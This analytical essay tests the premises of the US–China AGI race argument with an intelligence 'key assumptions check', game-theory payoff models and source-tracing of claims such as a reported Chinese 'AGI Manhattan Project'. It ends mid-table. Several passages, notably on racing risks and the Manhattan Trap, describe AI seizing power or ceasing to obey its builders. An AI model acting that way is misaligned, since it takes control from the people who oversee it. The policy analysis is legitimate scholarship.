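# Checking the key assumptions behind the US–China AGI race

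## The race argument and the method for checking it

According to the race argument, the United States must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, because whichever country gets there first will gain lasting dominance. AGI means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Many American politicians and technology executives accept the argument, and it affects how Washington treats China and American AI companies.

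The race argument goes roughly like this. China is also trying to build AGI. The first country to have it can use it to build still better AI and pull away from the others. A lead of a few months could therefore decide which country is stronger for decades, and whoever comes second gets very little. The United States is ahead now and can stay ahead by keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands, provided it doesn't slow its own companies down. President Donald Trump has put it more briefly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

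People mostly use the argument to say what the United States should not do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the Trump administration has declared it will "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. The paper also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

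The argument also bears on the 2026 calls to slow development of the most capable ("frontier") systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress. Two days later the New York Times reported Trump's view that a smart president is enough to keep AI under control. His slogan about winning comes from that report. Anyone who proposes a slowdown now has to answer the objection that China would reach AGI first.

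The strength of that objection depends on its premises. If they are sound, an American slowdown that China did not match could be a very serious mistake. If one of them is false, the United States may be taking on large risks to win a contest that doesn't exist or doesn't offer the expected prize. Rendall and colleagues list three of those risks: a rival might overtake the United States anyway, the competition might set off a war, and humans might lose control of the AI. They oppose the race, and their claims need evidence as much as Trump's slogan does.

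### The terms

A premise of the race argument can be true under one definition of AGI and false under another. Rendall and colleagues use AGI to mean AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, which is close to the meaning given above. Other people set the bar much lower, and a few researchers say AGI has already arrived. If they are right, AGI came without giving any country dominance over the others, so the race argument has to be about something stronger. Under a more demanding definition, the arrival date is still very uncertain. Respondents to a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shortened quickly, and many people in the field now expect AGI within a decade.

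**Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs. Much of the race argument's force comes from superintelligence rather than AGI itself. A country with a large supply of artificial office workers would be rich, but it is harder to see why it would be unbeatable. AGI is supposed to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI speeds up AI research, the improved AI speeds it up further, and progress accelerates sharply. Researchers have suggested that this loop could run through software, better chip designs and the capacity to manufacture chips at scale. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

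A **decisive strategic advantage** is superiority great enough to dominate all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means more than having the best army or the largest economy. Scholars of international relations call the present world an anarchy because no authority stands above the states, and a state with a decisive advantage could end that condition by placing itself above the others. Some analysts worry, for example, that advanced AI might undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile defence that stops every missile.

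A winner-take-all outcome is slightly different, because the first to arrive gets nearly all the benefit and latecomers get almost nothing. A country could in principle win a large military edge while the economic gains from AI spread everywhere, so the two claims need separate evidence.

**Compute** is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. For at least a decade the field has relied on deep learning, in which developers improve performance by using ever more data and compute. This is why chips come up so often in arguments about China. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them (the "chip controls") in the hope that less compute will mean weaker Chinese AI and a longer American lead. A lead here is the number of months by which one country's best systems are ahead of the other's.

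An **open-weight model** is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run and modify the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model. If it puts them online instead, people in any country can use them, and the company can't take them back. Open-weight models matter to the race argument because it is difficult to shut latecomers out of a technology they can download.

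### The key assumptions check

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge what foreign governments want and can do, often while those governments hide both. The race argument is a judgment of the same type. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 handbook for analysts, opens with the difficulty of making such judgments and includes a technique called the key assumptions check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes the check as a systematic effort to make explicit, and to question, the assumptions that guide how an analyst reads the evidence. American agencies took up such techniques more widely after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but they have done little to measure whether the techniques improve analysis.

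Two of the biases that Artner and colleagues describe seem especially likely to affect American thinking about Chinese AI. One is mirror imaging, the tendency to assume that foreign leaders would act much as one's own would in their place. An American who thinks that AGI is the greatest prize in history may find it hard to imagine a Chinese official who disagrees. The other is groupthink, a preference for agreement that discourages group members from offering other views.

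*Key Assumptions Check*, a set of published notes on the technique, sets out the check in four steps. The analysts first write down the current judgment where everyone can see it. This matters because people who repeat the slogan "winning AI" may not agree on whether it means, for example, selling the most software or ruling the world. The wording of a question can also hide a premise. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion volume to the CIA's, gives the example of asking whether the Taiwanese government will collapse when China launches rockets into Taiwan, which assumes that China will launch them. "How can the United States reach AGI before China?" similarly assumes that China is heading for AGI and that the order of arrival matters.

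Next the analysts list every premise that must be true for the judgment to be valid, whether or not anyone has stated it. Unstated premises are harder to find because the people who hold them no longer notice them. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which draws on a 2015 text by Beebe and Pherson, therefore recommends bringing in outsiders. One unstated premise in the race argument is that the country which builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Advocates seldom mention this, but if it is false, being first isn't obviously a victory for anyone.

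Then comes the challenge. For each premise the analysts ask why it must be true and whether it would be true under all conditions. The notes break this into smaller questions:

- How confident are we that the premise is correct, and why?
- What circumstances or information might undermine it?
- Is it really a key uncertainty that people are treating as a settled fact?
- Could it have been true in the past but be less so now?

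The last of these deserves more weight in AI than in most subjects. A claim about how far ahead American models were may have been well supported two years ago and still be repeated in speeches after that support has gone. Dustin MacDonald's 2017 account of the technique adds a useful reversal, which is asking what would have to be possible for the premise to be false, and then whether that makes sense.

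Finally, the analysts cut the list down to the premises that the judgment needs. A simple test is to suppose that a premise is false and see whether the conclusion still follows. Many advocates believe that AGI will arrive within a few years, which makes the argument more urgent, but someone who expected AGI in 2045 could still hold that the United States has to get there first. The date is therefore not a key premise. The argument does need the premise that a lead can turn into dominance, because otherwise there is no particular reason to be first.

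*Key Assumptions Check* uses the CIA's own example, the sniper case of October 2002, when someone was shooting people apparently at random around Washington. The working theory was that the shooter was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. Those five assumptions varied widely in how well they were supported. Past serial killings made it highly likely that the shooter was a man and fairly likely that he acted alone. They were weaker evidence that he was white, and police would have taken a real risk by ruling out suspects who weren't. Military training was possible. The van assumption rested on witness reports, in a region full of white vans.

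The police eventually arrested John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo. Both were Black, and they were travelling in a blue Chevrolet sedan. Muhammad had served in the army, so the police's description was partly right. This is common, and it is a reason to examine premises one at a time. A check in the first week could not have identified the killers, but it could have shown the police which parts of their description were too weak to justify ignoring a blue car.

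### Ratings, repetition and signposts

Once the list is short, each premise needs a rating. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and Randolph Pherson developed the technique further in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), and their scale has three levels. In the wording that suits the race argument:

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| Solid | Good evidence supports the premise, and no likely development would overturn it |
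| Holds with caveats | The premise is true under conditions that the analyst can name |
| Unsupported | Nobody has produced adequate evidence for the premise, or the evidence points the other way |

Some versions of the scale call the middle level "uncertain". "Holds with caveats" is more demanding, because the analyst has to state the caveats. A premise rated unsupported, the bottom level, may still turn out to be true. The rating only means that a judgment shouldn't rest on it yet. Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, a guide to the method, treats such premises as key uncertainties and recommends first investigating those that carry the most weight and have the least evidence behind them. The scale applies equally to sceptics' premises. A lack of evidence that China is racing does not by itself make "China is not racing" a solid premise.

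The rating has to follow from evidence, and how often people repeat a premise is poor evidence. Practically everyone in AI correctly says that training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, but before 2003 a great many officials wrongly said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could have told these cases apart by the amount of repetition alone. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns its analysts that assumptions and weak judgments can turn into "fact" over time, and that they may be misled by circular reporting, where several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from one origin. It advises them to assess the source and the information separately, since an excellent source can pass on something it heard third-hand. For the race argument, this means investigating who first made a claim and who copied it separately from what evidence there is that the claim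 is true, because a claim that began as a guess by an interested party may still be correct.

A rating also needs signposts, which are observable events that would raise or lower it. Writing these down beforehand makes an unwelcome event harder to explain away. The U.S. Army's intelligence analysis manual, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), gives the procedure. Analysts set out competing hypotheses and list indicators for each one, meaning the activities, statements or events they would expect to see if it were true. They review the lists regularly and judge which hypothesis fits best from the number of indicators that have changed.

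Suppose an analyst is comparing two hypotheses: the Chinese state is sprinting towards AGI, or its policy is to spread existing AI through factories and public services. If the state is sprinting, the analyst would expect it to concentrate compute in a few laboratories with an explicit mandate to build AGI. If it is spreading existing AI, most of the money and official attention would go to applications. A good signpost is evidence that would be surprising if the other hypothesis were true, so a budget that funded both AGI laboratories and applications would do little to help the analyst choose between them.

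The Army manual cautions against relying on a single indicator, partly because an adversary may be trying to deceive. One speech by a Chinese leader about AGI, or one denial, is weak grounds for changing a rating. Indicators also become outdated, so analysts have to keep checking that each one still means what it did when they chose it. Where a premise is critical and remains in doubt, the manual recommends following up with "what if?" analysis, in which the analyst assumes that a surprising event has happened and works backwards to explain it. For the race argument, an analyst might assume that China reached AGI six months before the United States and that five years later neither country dominated the other, and then ask what must have happened in between.

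## Writing the argument out as a list of premises

Trump's slogan about winning AI contains no reasons, so an analyst has to look for the premises in longer texts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote one of these, the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which reportedly had some influence in Washington. He says that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China can still compete. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this passage as the essence of the view it opposes. Aschenbrenner also says that once an American victory is certain, the United States should offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in exchange for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

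Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, is more guarded. He wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and thinks they may be able to turn it into a durable advantage. The best outcome he imagines is an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. But the prize it describes goes to the country with the largest AI ecosystem, which is not necessarily the first to build AGI.

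The two essays leave out some of the steps between AGI and dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them from the writings of people who hold what it calls the "dominance doctrine". In this account, even a small gap between the leading country and the others keeps widening during an intelligence explosion. The leader uses its AI to design and mass-produce weapons and defences that could disable its rivals cheaply. Finally, it stops every other AI programme, by threat or by force, which makes its position permanent.

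With the missing steps filled in, the race argument looks like this:

1. China is pursuing AGI.
2. Chip controls can preserve an American lead.
3. Even a small lead is decisive, because the leader can turn it into a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The winner takes all, so a country that comes second can't make up the loss later.
5. AGI is feasible soon.
6. The winner keeps control of its AI.
7. Racing serves the United States better than restraint does, including restraint that China might share.

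Therefore the United States should reach AGI before China, which means speeding up its own AI development and hindering China's.

Advocates seldom state premise 7, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Someone could accept every other premise and still think a treaty would be better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also worked on the paper by Rendall and colleagues, find four assumptions behind the race argument: (1) AGI is feasible soon; (2) a country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage; (3) a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and (4) some other country is racing, or is likely to.

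Their feasibility assumption is premise 5. Their assumption about other countries is a looser form of premise 1, since it holds even if China hasn't started but probably will. Their assumption about strategic advantage combines several premises. It requires that somebody controls the AGI (premise 6) and that control brings dominance, but it leaves open how long a lead the winner needs (premise 3) and whether latecomers can recover (premise 4). They ask whether any country should race, so none of their four assumptions covers chip controls (premise 2), which are one American method of winning. Their remaining assumption, that it matters whether a rival can dominate you, hardly needs checking.

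Many American advocates of racing also make the moral claim that the world would be better off if democracies won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss only national self-interest, because racing is easier to defend as good for the United States than as good for everyone.

### Removing one premise at a time

Premise 1 is key because the argument for hurrying would fail if China weren't pursuing AGI and wouldn't start. The United States could then take as long as it liked. Evidence that China isn't racing today wouldn't be enough to refute the premise, because an advocate could still argue that China is likely to race later.

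The plan to withhold chips from China so that the United States has time to spare depends on premise 2. If chip controls didn't work, the United States could no longer count on that time, and withholding chips would cost American companies sales for nothing. The country might still stay ahead by outspending China or hiring better researchers, and some advocates would say that it had to hurry even more.

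Without premise 3, a lead of a few months would not be decisive. The United States would still want to avoid falling many years behind, but a six-month pause would no longer look like surrender. Since people use the race argument mainly against slowing down, it would lose most of its practical force.

Premise 4 is harder to classify. If latecomers get a good share of the economic benefits but the first country can still disarm everyone else, there is still a military case for being first. If nobody gains military dominance but the first country's companies permanently shut all others out of the market, there is still an economic case. Because premises 3 and 4 can each partly substitute for the other, removing them one at a time understates how much the argument depends on the pair. A sceptic has to refute both to defeat the whole argument.

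Premises 5 and 6 concern feasibility and control. If nobody can build AGI, there is nothing to race for, though a distant date would mainly make the race less urgent. Control matters more, because a country that can't control its AI hasn't won anything. Amadori and colleagues use control to separate the dominance doctrine from the "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect much the same rapid progress but think humans will lose control of the result. Neither premise depends much on anything specific to the United States or China, so a check of the rivalry can assume both. Any verdict on premises 1 to 4 is then conditional on that assumption, and anyone who thinks loss of control is likely has a reason to reject the race regardless of the verdict.

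### The race for market share

If premises 3 and 4 are both false, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would say that there is no race. In their view, a race needs a finish line, and a decisive strategic advantage is the only plausible one. Countries compete to have a larger GDP, for example, but there is no GDP race. Without such an advantage, a country that came second in AI would not be at another country's mercy and could eventually catch up.

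Many people in Washington would go on talking about a race anyway, because they have another one in mind. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has argued that the measure of success is market share: the United States is winning if most of the world runs on American chips and models. This argument has premises of its own:

- Governments and companies abroad will choose between American and Chinese technology.
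- Switching is expensive once they have built on one country's chips and software, so early sales last.
- The country that supplies the most users earns money for research and sets the standards that others follow.
- Selling chips abroad strengthens the United States more than it strengthens the buyers.

None of these mentions AGI. Someone who expected AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, could accept all four. The four premises fit well with what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", a group of views in which AI takes over much of the work people do now but doesn't let one country prevail over all the others.

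The two arguments give opposite advice about selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. In a race to AGI, the United States should refuse, because every chip adds to its rival's compute. It should sell if the race is for market share, because refusing sends the customer to a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei. The Action Plan draws on both arguments, calling for exports of American AI to allies and partners and for stricter enforcement of chip controls. These policies are consistent as long as the customers are allies. When the customer is Chinese, the two arguments conflict, and saying only that the United States must "win" gives no reason to sell or to refuse.

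Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older goal of keeping a general technological advantage over China. Writing in December 2024, they thought the older goal was still the dominant view in American politics, even though a congressional commission had just recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They also argue that the United States can pursue that advantage without racing to superintelligence.

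### Does racing pay?

Premise 7 compares two policies whose results depend on what China does. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to model two countries that can each race or hold back, and they score each outcome by how good it is for a country.

The first set of payoffs matches the race argument. A country that races while its rival holds back gets 4, and the rival gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the other side does. The same reasoning applies to China, so both countries race and get 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

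Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because they think advocates underestimate the dangers. They name five: AI with the wrong goals seizes power, whoever controls AGI misuses it, a rival starts a preventive war, a series of disruptions adds up to collapse, or people gradually hand power over to AI systems. Technical research on making AI do what its designers intend directly addresses only the seizure of power. A race also leaves less time for that research. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Advocates reply that researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by working with it, so slowing AI progress also slows that research, and that delay postpones cures and economic growth.

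Whoever is right, the change from 2 to 1 does not affect the United States' choice, because it still prefers 4 to 3 if China holds back and 1 to 0 if China races.

The next revision lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country may not get a decisive advantage. Rivals might steal its models, for instance, or sabotage its data centres. If China holds back, racing and restraint now both give the US 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is correct in the strict sense, because racing isn't better in every case. But it is still better if China races and never worse than restraint, so a cautious government with these payoffs would probably race.

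Only their last change gives the United States a positive reason to hold back. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the dangers and might also ease military tension. The United States now does better by holding back if China does too.

| Payoffs | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Best if China holds back | Best if China races |
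|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race argument | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Being first is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either | Race |
| Cooperation is worth more | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Hold back | Race |

The bottom row is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each country wants to do what the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint, so the difficulty is being sure that the other will hold back.

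All these numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to pay attention only to their order. The change from 2 to 1 doesn't alter that order, so their long discussion of danger doesn't affect the matrix at that point. It would have had more effect if they had also lowered the payoff for racing alone, since an AI that escapes human control is a disaster whether or not China is racing too. They mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If mutual racing were worth less than 0 for that reason, the United States should hold back even if China raced.

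*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), replaces the invented payoffs with variables. In its model, two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Getting there first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI or a war.

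When both keep to the normal pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and pays *c*, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the shared harm *c* is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, mutual restraint is stable as well. Suppose, with made-up figures, that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the slower country still wins a quarter of the time. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 80, or 20. If *c* is 15, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 30, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. If second place is instead worth 60, because latecomers can buy or copy the technology, the gain falls to 10, and a *c* of 15 is enough to make restraint stable. The smaller the gap in value between first and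 second place, the less shared harm it takes to make restraint stable.

If the rival is already accelerating, joining in restores an even chance of being first without adding to the cost *c*. Racing is therefore always the best response to racing in this model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one.

In another version of their model, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI might arrive in any round. The less likely it is to arrive in a given round, the more the countries care about the ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If those returns are better when both keep to the normal pace than when both hurry, patience makes cooperation stable. Belief that AGI is near makes cooperation less stable, so premise 5 affects the prospects for cooperation as well as the urgency of the argument. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies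 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that they could also create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. In their model, restraint makes AGI safer but doesn't prevent it, and one country always comes second. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, assumes instead that if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. A country that builds alone has a probability *p* of losing control and suffering a catastrophe of size *D*, and otherwise wins something worth *W*. Building alone is better than mutual restraint only when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*. If *D* is nine times *W*, the two options are equal when *p* is 10%, and at any higher probability a country does better to hold back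 if the other side does.

This calculation leaves out how bad it would be to lose to China, because if China isn't building, there is no race to lose. Aschenbrenner's warnings about a Chinese victory therefore support racing only if China would build superintelligence whatever the United States did. This makes the argument depend on premise 1 more than advocates usually recognize. Their best answer is to agree with Abraham and colleagues that if somebody will build AGI sooner or later, the harm of coming second matters even when both countries are being careful.

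### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman instead accept the premises that motivate a race and ask what else would follow from them. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this and care most about survival.

A Chinese government that met this description would see an American project as a threat to its existence, especially if superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent. It would then have a reason to attack while it still could, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack and argue that each fails. China might not realise what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States might hide the project, but they doubt anyone could hide something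 so large. China might also hold off because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Successful Chinese espionage might also make an attack unnecessary, but it would wipe out the lead that the race was supposed to produce.

The same assumptions make loss of control both more dangerous and more likely. An AI that can defeat the Chinese military can presumably defeat the American one, so its builders would be in great danger if it stopped obeying them. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, because other countries could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. A sudden jump would also leave the least time for methods of control to catch up. The faster progress has to be for a small lead to matter, the harder it is to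 believe that the leader stays in control, so premises 3 and 6 are in tension.

Even an obedient superintelligence would give the people who ran it the same advantage over American courts, voters and generals that it gave the United States over China. An American victory could therefore end democracy at home, which is a reason to doubt the moral claim that a race would protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. The best reply for an advocate of racing starts from another of their examples. Suppose the United States believes that racing gives it a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence,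 and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as the disaster. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the United States would then race, because 10% is less than 20%. They answer that the United States can influence the 20%, and by the same arithmetic an agreement that brought it below 10% would make restraint the better choice. The remaining disagreement is about how far China can be trusted or monitored, which assigning payoffs can't settle.

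The reply gets stronger when one country is ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, so they have no stake in defending the race. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and vary how far ahead one country is. When the two are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear losing control of AI, a race is the only stable outcome. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other sees a chance to overtake it and keeps going. An American advocate of racing could say that this would happen if the United States slowed down. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited, but they think growing fear of uncontrolled AI is enlarging it. Some of their evidence for this is American,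 such as a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable, and Washington can learn little from it about how frightened Beijing is.

The advocate disagrees with Katzke and Futerman most directly about verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to detect. The advocate can add that companies already use their largest data centres to train ordinary commercial models, so a satellite photograph of one doesn't show what its owner is training.

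## Tracing the claims to their first source

An advocate of racing and a sceptic could agree on every payoff in these models and still favour opposite policies because they disagree about what China is doing. Hardly anyone in the American debate can check this in person, so most people rely on reports, which have often passed through several people before reaching a senator or a newspaper reader. An analyst therefore has to find out which reports contain evidence before weighing the premises.

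The procedure has five steps:

1. Follow each citation back to the first person who made the claim.
2. Count independent sources instead of mentions.
3. Ask what the first source observed.
4. Ask who gains if people believe the claim.
5. Do the same with the opposite claim.

Following citations back is tedious but mostly mechanical. The analyst copies the exact wording at each stage, because claims change as people pass them on. For example, people restate a forecast as a fact, or company spending as government spending.

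Counting sources this way guards against circular reporting, but even independent speakers may have no evidence. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the two remarks as a sign of how far both parties accept the idea. But both senators were stating a goal, not reporting anything about China, so their agreement is not evidence that China is racing.

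Who gains from a claim affects how much an analyst learns from hearing it, though an interested party may still be right. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company selling AI to the army would warn of a Chinese threat 90% of the time if the threat were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. An analyst who started at even odds should move only to about 53% on hearing the warning. Now suppose the company makes a claim that will reduce its sales, and that it would make this claim 30% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false. An analyst who started at even odds should move to about 91%. The company's motive makes its warning very weak evidence, but doesn't make the threat less likely.

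### Why repetition persuades

People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first showed it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). In three sessions, two weeks apart, college students read 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, on matters they were unlikely to know about. They rated their confidence that each statement was true on a scale from one to seven. Twenty statements appeared in every session and the other 40 were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed about the same.

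Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr tested the effect again in *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), with 567 people and hypotheses registered in advance. They varied the time between the first and second reading from a few minutes to a month. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The difference shrank as the delay grew, but some remained after a month.

A common explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is a reasonable rule of thumb when many people have checked a statement separately, but not when they have all copied it. The effect is less than half a point on a seven-point scale, too small to change a sceptic's mind, and trivia questions are very different from intelligence briefings. Still, an official in Washington hears about the race with China far more often than the students in Hasher's study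 heard any statement.

American officials have overestimated a rival in this way before. In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The analysts had seen Soviet tests but not missiles in such numbers, and were estimating what Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his country was making missiles like sausages. The US Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, and John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, analysts had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four, and the United States was well ahead. But the Soviet Union did want a large missile force, and by the early 1970s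 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

### The Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, reportedly warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China. To keep up, he said, OpenAI would need government funding in the billions. The story comes from "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covers the reporting behind it.

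When the officials asked for evidence, Altman answered, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), a summary of the *New Yorker* account, adds that Altman made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof that never came. The officials looked into it and found no sign of such a project. One of them later said, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

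So the first known source did not describe anything he had observed, and he was asking for money. An intelligence agency can miss a secret programme, especially a new one, so the failed search is weaker evidence against one than a photograph of an empty missile base would be. China's State Council also published a national AI plan in 2017, with the goal of leading the world by 2030. That was a public plan for industry, but it could easily have started a rumour of a secret project to build AGI.

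Kanchwala goes further and suggests that Altman may have deliberately exaggerated the threat or invented it. The reported facts don't settle that, and he may have believed what he had heard. One internal proposal at OpenAI was to have countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for the company's technology, which suggests that some people there didn't see China only as an enemy. But the proposal came from unnamed colleagues and shows little about what Altman thought.

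The debunking also has a single origin. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, repeats the same anecdote and quotation and credits the *New Yorker*. The two retellings and the original therefore count as one source, which depends on an official whom neither retelling names. It is a better source than Altman's, because the officials heard the claim and then looked for the project, but sceptics don't add confirmation by repeating the story.

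### The Commission's recommendation

The 2024 call for a Manhattan-style AGI programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. Rendall and colleagues quote the Commission's annual report that November as describing a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI more strictly than most people do, as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted Congress to give multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department to give their supplies its highest priority rating.

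The word "racing" suggests a competitor. When the report came out, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the US military, and he later became an under secretary of state.

The report's evidence is about Chinese AI in general. Its chapter on emerging technologies covers topics including state support for the industry, military interest in AI and the progress of Chinese models. These show that the Chinese government cares about AI, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that it had a programme to build AGI. The recommendation itself cites no evidence of one. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who opposes a race, examined the report that month and called its evidence threadbare.

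At a February 2024 Commission hearing that Helberg co-chaired, an analyst from the think tank CNAS (2024) warned that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". This secrecy makes it harder to rule out a hidden programme, but it doesn't help establish that one exists.

In 2017 Altman said that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI, and in 2024 an official American body recommended one for the United States. Someone who hears both might take the recommendation as confirmation of Altman's claim, although neither establishes that the Chinese project existed. The recommendation can be good advice even if China isn't racing yet, but citing it as a finding about China is a mistake.

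### "Three times" as much

On 18 July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, testified before a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. AFCEA, an association for military communications, quotes him in its report of the hearing, *AI: China's Strengths and Weaknesses*, as saying that China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. government on AI". TIME and Fox News also reported the claim, in different words. Wang gave the amounts to a Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2023).

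| Version | Who spends in China | Who spends in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's spoken words, in AFCEA | "China" | The government |
| TIME | "China" | "The U.S.", on developing AI tools |
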